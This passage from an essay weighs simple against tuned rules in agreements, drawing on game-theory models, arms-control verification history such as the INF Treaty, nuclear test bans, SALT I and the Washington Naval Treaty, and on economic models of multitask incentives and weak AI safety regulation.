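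The figures in this example are invented. A benefit in the next period counts for 95% of one now (δ = 0.95). A complex, tuned rule brings each side a benefit of 10 per period, but because it depends on difficult judgements, it produces a false alarm 10% of the time and catches only 40% of cheating. A crude rule brings each side only 7, but it has a 1% false-alarm rate and catches 90% of cheating.

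| Rule | Value of the deal to each side | Largest gain from cheating that it withstands |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned rule | 69 | 20 |
| Crude rule | 118 | 99 |
| Tuned rule, with false alarms cut to about 3.7% | 118 | 41 |
| Tuned rule, with no false alarms | 200 | 76 |
| Tuned rule, with all cheating caught but false alarms still at 10% | 69 | 59 |

The tuned rule is better in every period it operates, but it lasts only ten periods on average before a false alarm ends it, while the crude rule lasts a hundred. If its false-alarm rate falls below about 3.7%, the tuned rule becomes more valuable than the crude one. Even with no false alarms, it still gives less protection against cheating because it catches too few cheats. To match the crude rule in both value and protection, it has to produce fewer false alarms and miss fewer cheats. That is difficult because inspectors who demand stronger evidence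 before raising an alarm will accuse fewer honest parties but also miss more cheats.

In this example, the crude rule's benefit per period could fall a long way, from 7 to about 4.1, before the deal became less valuable than the one under the tuned rule. Its detection rate matters more for deterrence. A rule that is simple to state can still be hard to check, and if the crude rule covered something easy to hide and caught less than about 19% of cheating, it would deter less than the tuned rule does.

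The parties' patience matters too. If δ were 0.8, perhaps because both sides expected their rivalry to end soon, the tuned rule would be worth 36 and the crude rule 34, because the crude deal's long life would count for less. The crude rule would still withstand a gain from cheating of 24, compared with 9 for the tuned rule. Neither rule would hold if a single breach could win the whole race.

### Punishing less

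Ending a good deal forever because of one alarm is a harsh response, and much of the crude rule's advantage comes from it. Suppose instead that an alarm suspends the deal for T periods, after which both sides return to it. The value of the deal becomes

V = c / (1 − δ(1 − f) − fδ^(T+1)),

and it withstands a gain from cheating of up to (d − f)(δ − δ^(T+1))V. A shorter suspension makes false alarms less costly, which helps the tuned rule more because it has more of them. With a suspension of five periods, the tuned rule is worth 140 and the crude rule 134. But the punishment also deters less. The tuned rule now withstands a gain of only 9, and the crude rule 26.

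The sensible length of suspension is therefore the shortest one that still makes cheating unprofitable:

| Gain from cheating once | Tuned rule | Crude rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 periods; deal worth 157 | 1 period; deal worth 139 |
| 15 | 15 periods; deal worth 99 | 3 periods; deal worth 136 |
| 50 | No suspension is long enough | 12 periods; deal worth 129 |

With these figures, the tuned rule is the better choice when cheating gains no more than about 9. Above that, it needs such long suspensions that the harm from false alarms outweighs the benefit of its better fit, and above about 20 it can't sustain the deal at all. The case for a crude rule is therefore strongest when the parties have most to gain by cheating.

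Even a short suspension can be hard to carry out, because of the same renegotiation problem that weakened the fines in Maskin and Tirole's contracts. If the threat of suspension deters both sides from cheating, both can infer that every alarm is false, and both would rather continue the deal than suspend it. A simple rule makes this problem arise less often but doesn't remove it.

### Do states break agreements on purpose?

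In the model, parties cheat when it pays. Chayes and Chayes think governments usually break treaties for other reasons. They assume that states tend to comply, though they acknowledge that nobody can prove this or its opposite with statistics. Governments put great effort into negotiating treaties that suit them, and officials then follow the rules by routine. Chayes and Chayes consider deliberate violation rare. More often, a state falls short because the treaty is ambiguous, the state lacks the money or skill to do what it promised, or large social and economic changes take time.

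Treaties have gaps for much the same reasons as contracts, and negotiators who disagree often settle on vague wording, as Diver expected. With no court to settle the meaning, a government can follow its own reading in good faith while its partner sees a breach. In the model's terms, ambiguity raises the false-alarm rate. Chayes and Chayes would rather the parties talk the matter through than punish each other, and they think a treaty needs only an acceptable level of compliance.

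This is an argument for clarity, but not always for a short, simple rule. American negotiators tried to reduce ambiguity by adding detail, and their treaties grew from a nuclear test ban of two or three pages to an arms-reduction treaty the size of a telephone book. Chayes and Chayes warn that detail creates loopholes, because readers may assume that whatever the text doesn't mention is permitted. They add that only a few experts may end up understanding the rules. They also argue that a broad standard can work better than detailed regulations if the parties trust whoever applies it. NATO's founding treaty has lasted with very general wording, but its members are allies, and rivals will find it harder to establish that trust.

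Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that a high rate of compliance may show only that treaties require little. They compare treaties to school orchestras. Suppose a school board cuts rehearsals, and the orchestras switch to easier music and make no more mistakes than before. The board may wrongly conclude that rehearsals are useless. Governments also choose what to attempt, and they rarely spend years negotiating an agreement they expect to be broken.

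Downs and colleagues compare treaties by their depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, a repeated game, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and value the next period at 0.95 times the current one. As the agreed tariff cut gets larger, the gain from cheating rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. Two periods of punishment are enough to support a 5% cut, but even a permanent end to cooperation can't support a cut of more than about 37%. False alarms, which the example leaves out, would lower that limit further.

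The historical evidence is mixed. Downs and colleagues point out that enforcement grew stronger as trade agreements and European integration became deeper, as their argument predicts. They acknowledge that the treaties at the end of the Cold War made large cuts in weapons without provisions for punishment, but reply that the Soviet Union was changing so much that the cuts may have been less of a sacrifice than they seemed. They may be right, but depth is hard to measure because it depends on what a government would have done without the treaty.

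Their criticism still limits what compliance rates can show. A complex agreement that everyone obeys may be well written, or the parties may have had little reason to break it. In the suspension example, the tuned rule did better when cheating gained 5 but failed when it gained 50. A good compliance record in shallow agreements is therefore weak evidence that a similar rule would hold in a deep one.

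Both sides of the debate can use the case of oil tankers, studied by the political scientist Ronald Mitchell, as evidence. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and ships commonly discharged many times the legal amount. Governments then agreed to require separate tanks for ballast water. The tanks were expensive and reduced the space for cargo, but nearly every owner who had to install them did so. A ship with the right tanks could still pollute, so the new rule covered only a proxy, but inspectors no longer had to catch a ship discharging oil. Those who favour managing compliance credit the fact that violations became easier to see. Downs and colleagues stress that ports could also now turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Detection and punishment improved together, so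 we can't tell from this case how much each contributed. But the punishment depended on the simpler rule, because a port could check a ship's equipment long after any oil it had spilled at sea had drifted away.

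## Are simple limits on weapons easier to verify?

A port can check a tanker's ballast tanks because the tanker has to come into port. Weapons inspectors have to travel to the site, often a military base, and the host may want to keep them out even if it is complying. Whether a simple limit makes their work easier depends on what they must show to prove a breach and what else they would see during the inspection.

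### A ban that a single missile could break

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned the United States and the Soviet Union from having any nuclear or conventional ground-launched missile with a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The dispute behind it began in the late 1970s, when the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach almost every European member of NATO. Anderson and Nelson recount in *The INF Treaty* (2019) that NATO decided in 1979 to station American missiles of similar range in Europe and to offer talks at the same time. At first, nobody proposed a total ban because it seemed too far-fetched.

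By the middle of 1991, the two countries had destroyed all 2,692 of their missiles in the banned range, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. Inspectors watched the destruction. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017), the treaty allowed up to 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five, and 10 for the five after that. Inspectors could also keep a permanent watch on missile production.

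The political scientists Christopher Blair and Joshua Schwartz argue in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) that a ban is much easier to verify than a cap because finding a single banned weapon proves a breach. In an invented example, a country secretly keeps ten missiles, and inspectors have a one in ten chance of spotting each one. Under a ban, they have a 65% chance of finding at least one. Under a cap of 100, a country with 110 missiles also has ten too many, but the inspectors will see only about 11 missiles, which doesn't prove a breach. To have a 65% chance of counting more than 100, they would need about a 92% chance of spotting each missile.

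A cap can gain some of a ban's advantage if every permitted missile carries a tag, since a single untagged missile then proves a breach. But a country can still hide extra missiles among the bases, crews and test flights that the cap allows. A ban without exceptions removes most of these opportunities, but the INF Treaty had an exception that turned out to matter.

### The missile that Russia tested in two halves

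The INF Treaty's missile ban was permanent, but its inspections ended in May 2001, as planned. Its drafters assumed that once the missiles were gone, the two countries would stay confident of that. A joint commission for settling disputes stopped meeting after October 2003. The United States did not convene it again until November 2016, more than three years after first confronting Russia over a new cruise missile, the 9M729.

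The INF Treaty allowed a country to test a missile from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to base the missile on ships or aircraft. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2018) describes how Russia used this exemption. Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each kind of test could pass as legal, but together they let Russia develop a mobile, ground-launched missile with a forbidden range. Russia denied any breach. By the American account, it acknowledged the missile only after the United States had published its name, and then said its range was too short to break the treaty.

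Finding a missile proves a breach only if both sides agree on what type it is. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty listed the older types by name, so an inspector who found an SS-20 had found a violation. An inspector who found a 9M729, a newer missile, would also have had to show how far it could fly, which depends on such things as its fuel and engine and can't be determined just by looking at the outside. The exemption for fixed launchers was even harder to police because it depended on where a country intended to base the missile. The treaty had a bright line for the weapons its drafters knew about, but applying it to a new weapon could require judgement.

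The United States was also reluctant to explain how it knew. Blair and Schwartz think this vagueness made Russia's denials more credible and let people suspect that American analysts had mistaken a legal sea-launched missile for an illegal one. In the language of contract theory, the United States could observe the breach but had trouble verifying it to anyone else. Blair and Schwartz argue that evidence from inspectors would have been harder to deny, and might even have deterred Russia. That seems right, but the treaty allowed inspections only at designated sites, so inspectors might never have seen a new missile that Russia tested elsewhere.

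By late 2018, Russia had deployed several battalions of the missile, according to American intelligence. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019.

### Was the ban too rigid?

Some critics blame the treaty's simplicity for its collapse. In 1987, the two superpowers had the world's most capable missiles of the kind it banned. By 2017, six countries had ballistic missiles in the upper part of the banned range, including China, Iran and North Korea. Blair and Schwartz report that about 95% of China's missiles would have broken the treaty if China had been a party. They suggest that a cap instead of a ban would have let Russia and the United States keep a few missiles to deal with these countries, and that a ban on nuclear missiles alone would have given Russia less reason to cheat. Anderson and Nelson also call the treaty a great success in its time but inflexible, since it had no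 expiry date and no regular review.

The treaty would have been harder to verify if it had capped the number of missiles or banned only nuclear ones. Under a cap, inspectors would have had to count missiles that could be moved at night. Under a ban on nuclear missiles alone, they would have had to find out which warhead a missile carried, because the same missile can often carry either a nuclear or a conventional one. The ban avoided both tasks by forbidding more than it strictly needed to.

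The history also only partly supports the idea that a more flexible text would have kept Russia in. In 2007, the two countries tried to adapt the treaty by jointly asking other states to join it. China and others did not want to give up missiles they considered important to their security, and no review procedure could have forced them to. Anderson and Nelson write that Russia decided to cheat after this attempt failed. However, American intelligence dates the missile's secret development to the mid-2000s, which would mean Russia had probably started before the appeal. Anderson and Nelson also acknowledge that Russia has violated other agreements, and that its hostility to treaties from that period would probably have endangered this one whatever its design.

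The ban's rigidity helps explain why Russia wanted to leave the treaty, but it is weaker evidence that a cap would have survived. The ban achieved most of its effect within three years, and more than thirty years passed before both countries were free of it.

### Three lines for nuclear tests

Governments have drawn three different lines to limit nuclear testing, and the simplest one to state has not been the simplest to check.

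The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Other countries can detect these tests from far away by their radioactive debris or other signals, so verification didn't require inspections on anyone's territory. Underground tests were harder to identify because their tremors can resemble those of small earthquakes. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections to tell the two apart, so the treaty left underground tests legal. The limit was easy to verify but badly under-inclusive. Both countries moved their testing underground, and each carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

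In 1974, the two countries agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tonnes of TNT. The limit was clear, but neither country could reliably measure whether the other was obeying it. Seismologists in one country had to infer the size of an explosion in the other from the strength of its tremors, which also depends on the rock. If the magnitude rises by 0.75 for each tenfold increase in explosive size, an error of 0.3 in the correction for local rock can multiply the estimated size by 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A legal test of 120 kilotons would then be estimated at 300 kilotons, twice the limit.

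The real dispute was over how to estimate the size of Soviet tests from their tremors. American analysts knew the rock at their own site in Nevada, which weakens tremors more than the rock at the main Soviet site does, so formulas based on Nevada could make Soviet tests look too large. The treaty was still stuck in the US Senate during Reagan's presidency amid arguments about Soviet cheating, according to Michael Krepon's *The return of nuclear testing?* (Arms Control Wonk). In 1988, each country let the other measure an explosion at its test site. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) credits such joint experiments with changing both governments' view of what their instruments could do. The treaty came into force in 1990 with new verification rules and the same 150-kiloton limit.

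The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It has not come into force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. Zero is the obvious place to set a limit on testing, but the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The United States takes it to mean any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. This reading allows experiments that stop just short of such a reaction and bans those that go slightly further, but the banned experiments can release too little energy for distant instruments to detect. A country can also muffle a larger test by conducting it in a big underground cavity, a technique called decoupling.

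The United States alleges that China has resumed nuclear testing, and officials from the two countries met quietly in 2026 to discuss the allegation, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). On 30 September, a US government agency set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests, The Straits Times reported in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). The explosion imitated a decoupled test, the kind China is alleged to conduct in secret, according to Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026). The Trump administration has also pushed for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites, according to Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site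 visits* (2026).

| Limit | What shows a breach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1963: no tests in the air, in space or under water | Debris or other signals that travel far | Underground tests stay legal |
| 1974: no underground test above 150 kilotons | A measurement of the explosion's size | An honest test can look like a breach |
| 1996: no nuclear explosions at all | Proof that a chain reaction took place | The smallest breaches leave little trace |

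The 1963 limit on nuclear tests was easy to check because its drafters set it where the evidence was good. The 150-kiloton and zero-yield limits are also simple to state, but the evidence is poor for tests close to either one. The main risk near 150 kilotons was mistaking a permitted test for a breach, while near zero it is more often missing a real breach.

### What else the inspectors would see

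Better evidence usually requires more access, which can endanger the country being inspected. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles may also learn where its defences are weak. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this tension is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a country is complying, but not so much that its rival could use the information to attack it or win an arms race.

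Their model has one country that might arm in secret and a rival that watches it. In each period, a secret attempt to arm succeeds with probability λ, in which case the rival finds out at once. If the attempt has not yet succeeded, the rival detects it with probability τ. A deal can hold without inspections if

δ(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ δλG − k.

Here S is what the two countries together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and G is how much more the cheat gets if it manages to arm than it gets after punishment. The cost of trying to arm is k, and δ is again the weight on the next period. The left side is the most the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

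Suppose δ is 0.95, S is 20 and k is 1.5:

| Chance that an attempt succeeds in one period (λ) | Gain from arming (G) | Detection rate the deal needs (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 15% |
| 20% | 60 | 40% |
| 30% | 40 | 32% |

A country's rival has to watch more closely when the weapon matters more or when the country can build it faster. If spies and satellites can't detect arming often enough, the country can make detection more likely by letting inspectors in. In the model, if inspections revealed nothing except whether the country was arming, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

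Inspections reveal more than violations, so a country can safely give only limited access. Suppose a deal needs inspections that catch at least 40% of attempts to cheat. If inspections become dangerous to the host only when they are thorough enough to catch 60%, the two sides can agree on any level in between. If they become dangerous at 30%, no level of inspection will satisfy both sides, even if both would prefer a deal to an arms race.

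The model leaves out false alarms, so it fits the 1996 test ban better than the 150-kiloton limit.

### Iraq, battleships and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three sets of cases. The first is Iraq between 1990 and 2003. The rule was simple, since Iraq was to have no weapons of mass destruction. We now know that it had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it still obstructed inspectors. It most protected Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the service that both hid the weapons programmes and guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Tapes of Saddam's meetings record officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American leaders mostly took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

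The second set comes from the years between the world wars, when the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear about any new one. Aircraft were much harder to monitor because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. France wanted inspections, and intrusive supervision of Germany after the First World War had shown that they could work. But Britain had let its military stocks run down and did not want anyone to see what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". Seeing it might have led France to stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it.

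During the Cold War, talks in 1964 on freezing the number of long-range missiles failed, but talks on a similar limit that ended in 1972 succeeded. In between, satellites had become good enough to count missile silos without inspections.

The other comparison is the INF negotiations. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspecting any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and other secrets. The negotiators settled for less in the second round, when the United States proposed intrusive inspections at only one production facility. A sensor there could tell whether a missile leaving the facility was of a banned type without revealing the details of the permitted ones. American officials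 knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but thought the sensor and the inspections would catch enough. Soviet leaders decided that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting the country.

The Cold War comparisons are the most persuasive evidence because they show an agreement becoming possible once monitoring improved or became less dangerous. But Soviet leadership and superpower relations also changed during those years, so the comparisons can't isolate the effect of monitoring. Governments that dislike a treaty for other reasons can also say that inspections would expose their secrets. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This makes the cases important, but it doesn't show that the trade-off explains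 40% of all failures to agree.

### When a simple rule needs less access

Coe and Vaynman argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons matter far more when the other side has none. This seems to contradict Blair and Schwartz, but both claims can be true, because a ban makes each weapon that inspectors find better evidence of a violation and may also increase the damage done by each one they miss.

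Which effect is larger depends on what weapons the countries have left. The INF Treaty banned missiles that made up a small part of the enormous American and Soviet arsenals. If the Soviet Union had hidden a dozen of them, the United States would still have had thousands of other nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The treaty could therefore benefit from the clarity of a ban and tolerate some missed violations. Iraq's neighbours had no such deterrent, and neither would a country that had given up its last nuclear weapon. In those cases, even a very simple ban may require inspectors to look almost everywhere.

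How easily a simple ban can be verified depends on what it bans. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the plutonium or enriched uranium for a bomb with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Both bans are total, and each can be stated in one sentence. Producing the material involves reactors and processing plants that are usually large, few and slow, so inspectors can concentrate on them. Turning it into weapons involves small workshops that could be on any military base, and what they do could pass for ordinary work with explosives. Inspectors would need far more access to verify the second ban, and would see far more secrets.

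Inspectors need little access to verify a simple rule when it covers something large, slow to build and unlike anything legal, and when a few missed violations would not change the balance of power. It also helps if the places they must inspect contain few other secrets. Warships and missile silos meet most of these conditions, but small nuclear tests, aircraft factories that can switch to bombers, and a defeated country's last hidden weapons do not, and simplifying the rule will not make them easier to verify. Sometimes the inspections have to be complex even when the rule is simple. The INF Treaty's ban was short, but negotiators took years to decide which buildings inspectors could enter and what their instruments could show them.

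### Doubts about the other side

How much monitoring a rule needs also depends on what each side believes about the other. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman counts about 225 arms-control agreements since 1713 and argues that governments are more likely to sign one when political upheaval in a rival country makes them less sure of its intentions. A change of leader or unrest can make an agreement more likely even if nobody knows whether the rival's new policy will be better or worse.

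Suppose a government is 90% sure that its rival would cheat, so it won't sign any agreement. If upheaval in the rival country lowers that figure to near 50%, a deal may be worth the risk, but only with intensive monitoring. Vaynman calls this "risking". A government that sees only a 10% chance of cheating may be content with an informal understanding and no monitoring. If its estimate rises towards 50%, it may want a written agreement with light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports, which Vaynman calls "hedging". The same simple limit might therefore be monitored by inspectors in the first case and through yearly reports in the second.

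The INF Treaty fits the first path. In September 1987, American officials were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate, and Soviet advisers were trying to work out how Reagan's falling popularity would affect American policy. Uncertainty creates an opportunity, but governments may not take it.

New START, the last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear weapons of Russia and the United States, capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads and included some deliberate simplifications. It counted each bomber as one warhead, though a bomber can carry many, so inspectors did not have to establish how many each one carried. When inspectors counted the warheads on a missile, the host country could cover them so that their number was visible but not their design. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The treaty expired in February 2026.

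The treaty had a fixed term and set caps rather than a ban, which made it easier to adapt than the INF Treaty, but nothing replaced it. Vladimir Putin offered to keep to its main limits while Russia and the United States worked out a new agreement, but Donald Trump declined. The United States wanted a better deal that included China, and a headline in the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) described the American "best" as becoming the enemy of the good. In December, Daryl Kimball wrote in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that no negotiations were under way with either Russia or China. The three countries' presidents had met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no limits.

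Kimball proposes that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France freeze the size of their nuclear forces, especially long-range missiles and bombers, and promise not to put more warheads on the missiles they already have. Both limits sound equally simple, but the second would be harder to verify. Satellites could do much of the checking for the first, at least for silos, submarines and bombers. They can't see how many warheads are inside a missile, so the five countries would have to let inspectors in to check the second.

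## How do parties get around a simple line?

A country could obey the first of Kimball's limits, the freeze on missiles and bombers, and still become more dangerous by putting more warheads on each missile. The proposal therefore needs the second limit, even though it is harder to check. Critics say simple rules in general have this problem, because people who run into a limit move their effort to whatever it leaves out. If enough effort moves, everyone can obey the rule while the danger stays the same or grows.

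### Paying for the part that can be measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) introduced the standard economic model of this problem. Its opening example is a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to neglect whatever the test doesn't cover, such as curiosity and creative thinking, and prefer a fixed salary.

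In the simplest version of the model, a worker has two tasks and the employer can measure the results of only one. Pay is a fixed wage plus a reward for each unit of measured results. Because the worker doesn't dislike all work, they will put in some hours for the fixed wage alone and divide them as the employer asks. But once the employer offers even a small reward for the measured task, the worker earns most by spending every hour on it.

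Suppose company A pays its safety team a fixed salary. The team spends 20 weeks running a published list of tests on a new model and 20 weeks looking for unlisted dangers. If t weeks on either task bring a safety benefit of 10√t, the total benefit is about 89. A then offers a bonus for each listed test. The team now works 60 weeks, all on the list, and the benefit falls to about 77. It would have to work 80 weeks on the list, twice its original total, to get back to 89.

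Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if a job is worth nothing when the worker neglects an unmeasured task, a fixed wage is better than any reward proportional to measured results, even if the measurement is exact.

If the worker does some of both tasks, a reward may still be worthwhile. With exact measurement, the best reward for an extra hour of measured work is

b − k × u,

where b is the value of that hour, k is the number of hours of unmeasured work it displaces, and u is the value of each of those hours. If b is 10, u is 8 and each measured hour displaces half an unmeasured one, the reward should be 6. If it displaces an hour and a quarter, the reward should be zero. The two kinds of work may also help each other, for instance if running the listed tests makes unlisted dangers easier to spot. Then k is negative and the reward should be more than 10.

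Some evidence from business fits the model. Contracts for commercial buildings often penalise late completion, but contracts for remodelling a home rarely do. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that this is because homeowners find it harder to specify and check quality, though they acknowledge that it may also be because homeowners often change the design halfway through.

The model also gives some support to simple prohibitions. An employer can encourage a task by restricting the alternatives, and Holmstrom and Milgrom find that these restrictions should be tightest when the main work is hard to measure. A could forbid its safety team from working on product launches, which would free time without favouring the listed tests. It could also give the listed tests to one team and the search for unlisted dangers to another, and pay a bonus only to the first team.

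To adapt the formula to a cap on a dangerous activity, suppose the cap prevents one unit of the activity, which would have done harm b, and k units of a substitute appear in its place, each doing harm u. The cap's net benefit is b − ku. A cap can therefore be worthwhile despite some displacement. It fails only if a lot of activity moves or if the substitute is much more dangerous.

### Fewer battleships, more cruisers

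The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922. According to the encyclopedia entry *Washington Naval Conference*, US secretary of state Charles Evans Hughes proposed at the opening session that countries stop building capital ships (battleships and similar large warships) for ten years and scrap 1.8 million tons of ships. The treaty capped total capital ship tonnage at 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. It also limited each new capital ship to 35,000 tons.

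Cruisers, which are smaller than battleships, could not exceed 10,000 tons each or carry guns larger than 8 inches, but the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* notes that the treaty didn't limit their number. The negotiators knew this. Hughes wanted to cap total cruiser tonnage in the same proportions as battleships, but Britain wanted far more cruisers than anyone else to protect its empire. The negotiators gave up on a total and quickly agreed on a maximum size large enough for the cruisers Britain was already building.

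The navies then competed to build cruisers of exactly the maximum size. In Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, the navy minister reported that Japan was building four cruisers of 7,100 tons and four of 10,000, and was not expected to start any more of the smaller type. Britain, the United States and Japan failed to solve the problem in 1927, but agreed in 1930 to cap their total cruiser tonnage.

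The treaty still went a good way toward its stated aim of reducing "the burdens of competition in armament" (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). The Taranaki Daily News (November 1922) reported that Japan would cut its naval budget from 393 million yen to 276 million. By 1925–26 the budget was down to 227 million (Hansard, 1925), 166 million a year less than before the cut. At the prices the minister gave, all eight cruisers together cost about 154 million yen, which was less than one year's saving, and Japan spread that cost over several years.

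The comparison by weight is similar. The eight cruisers totaled 68,400 tons, about as much as two of the largest battleships the treaty allowed, while Japan gave up 17 capital ships it had built or planned. These estimates are rough, and Japan was also building destroyers, submarines and aircraft carriers. A weak economy and the earthquake of 1923 would also have held back spending even without a treaty. Still, most of the effort saved on battleships probably did not go into cruisers.

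But money is only one measure of danger. The treaty capped the total tonnage of aircraft carriers, but it let navies convert some unfinished capital ships into them. Japan converted the Akagi and the Kaga, which both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. In 1922, most naval officers still thought battleships would decide wars at sea, so a drafter estimating u for carriers would probably have set it too low.

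### The same missiles with more warheads

The 1972 limit on long-range missiles had a more serious gap, because it did not restrict how many warheads each missile could carry. The limit was part of SALT I, the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. For five years, the two countries froze the number of land-based launchers and limited the number on submarines.

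The United States had 1,054 of these missiles on land and 656 on submarines. When each missile could strike only one target, together they could strike 1,710. By the late 1970s, 550 of the land-based missiles carried three warheads each and 496 of the submarine missiles carried about ten, and each warhead could be aimed separately. The same number of launchers could then strike about 7,300 targets. The Soviet Union began deploying similar missiles in the mid-1970s, some of which eventually carried ten warheads.

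The freeze probably didn't cause much of this growth, since the United States had begun deploying such missiles in 1970. The two countries had discussed banning them that year, but the United States insisted on inspections and the Soviet Union wanted to stay free to run tests the Americans had already done. They ended up limiting launchers but not warheads, since satellites could count only the launchers.

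The substitute, missiles with several warheads, was also more dangerous than the missiles it replaced. If every missile has one warhead, an attacker must use at least one missile for each one it destroys. If an attacking missile has ten warheads and aims two at each silo, it can destroy five missiles. Both sides then have more reason to fire first in a crisis.

To estimate what the freeze achieved, we have to guess how many silos the Soviet Union would otherwise have built. It had added close to 200 land-based missiles a year since the mid-1960s, and at that rate it would have added about 1,000 more in five years. But construction may already have been slowing. At a quarter of that rate, the freeze would have prevented about 250 silos, enough for 1,500 warheads at six per missile. It prevented almost no American silos, because the United States had no plans to build more.

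The freeze was therefore probably better than no limit, since the extra warheads were coming anyway and without it there would have been more missiles to carry them. But it limited the buildup far less than one would think from counting launchers. A second agreement in 1979 limited the number of missiles with several warheads and the number of warheads on each type of missile, but the US Senate never approved it.

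### When the other company does less

Displacement can also happen between companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025; published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in July 2026) studies a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a second company that adapts it for a particular use. In the paper's model, a low legal minimum for safety that applies only to the second company can make the final product less safe.

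The developer moves first and brings the product to some level of safety. The second company can then raise it further. Each pays a cost equal to the square of its own contribution, so large contributions are disproportionately expensive. A safer product earns more, and in the simplest version total revenue equals the final level of safety. If the companies split the revenue equally, the model gives these results:

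| Legal minimum | Developer contributes | Second company adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Second company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49, second company only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 0.40, second company only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.60, second company only | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the final product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

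With no rule, the second company adds 0.25 whatever the developer does, so the developer loses revenue if it cuts back. Under a minimum of 0.49, the second company must make up whatever the developer leaves out. The developer can then contribute nothing, saving 0.0625 in costs and losing only 0.005 in revenue. A minimum of 0.40 lowers safety further, to 0.40. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect, because the developer then earns more by contributing as before.

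Laufer and colleagues let the companies bargain over how to split the revenue. This changes how much each company contributes, but final safety in their example is still 0.49. They also prove that, with costs of this form, there is always a minimum slightly below the unregulated level that lowers safety, as long as both companies get a share of the revenue.

The last row of the table shows that setting a minimum for each company can double safety and leave both better off. The companies can't achieve this by promising each other to do more, because once the developer has invested, the second company does better by adding only 0.25. Both minimums are simple rules, so the remedy here is to cover the other company too, without making either rule more complicated. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) likewise recommends using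 constraints across the wider AI ecosystem.

The model assumes that one company's safety work can fully replace the other's. In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East), Laufer notes that a company using a developer's AI may struggle to find weaknesses inherited from the developer. This could make it harder for the developer to cut back its safety work if the second company can't meet the minimum alone, or make the cutback more harmful if inspectors can't see the weaknesses either. Laufer also says the model does not measure the effect of any existing law.

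### Would a vaguer line keep people further back?

If people go right up to a clear line, one answer is to make the line less clear. A company that doesn't know exactly where the limit is may stay well short of it.

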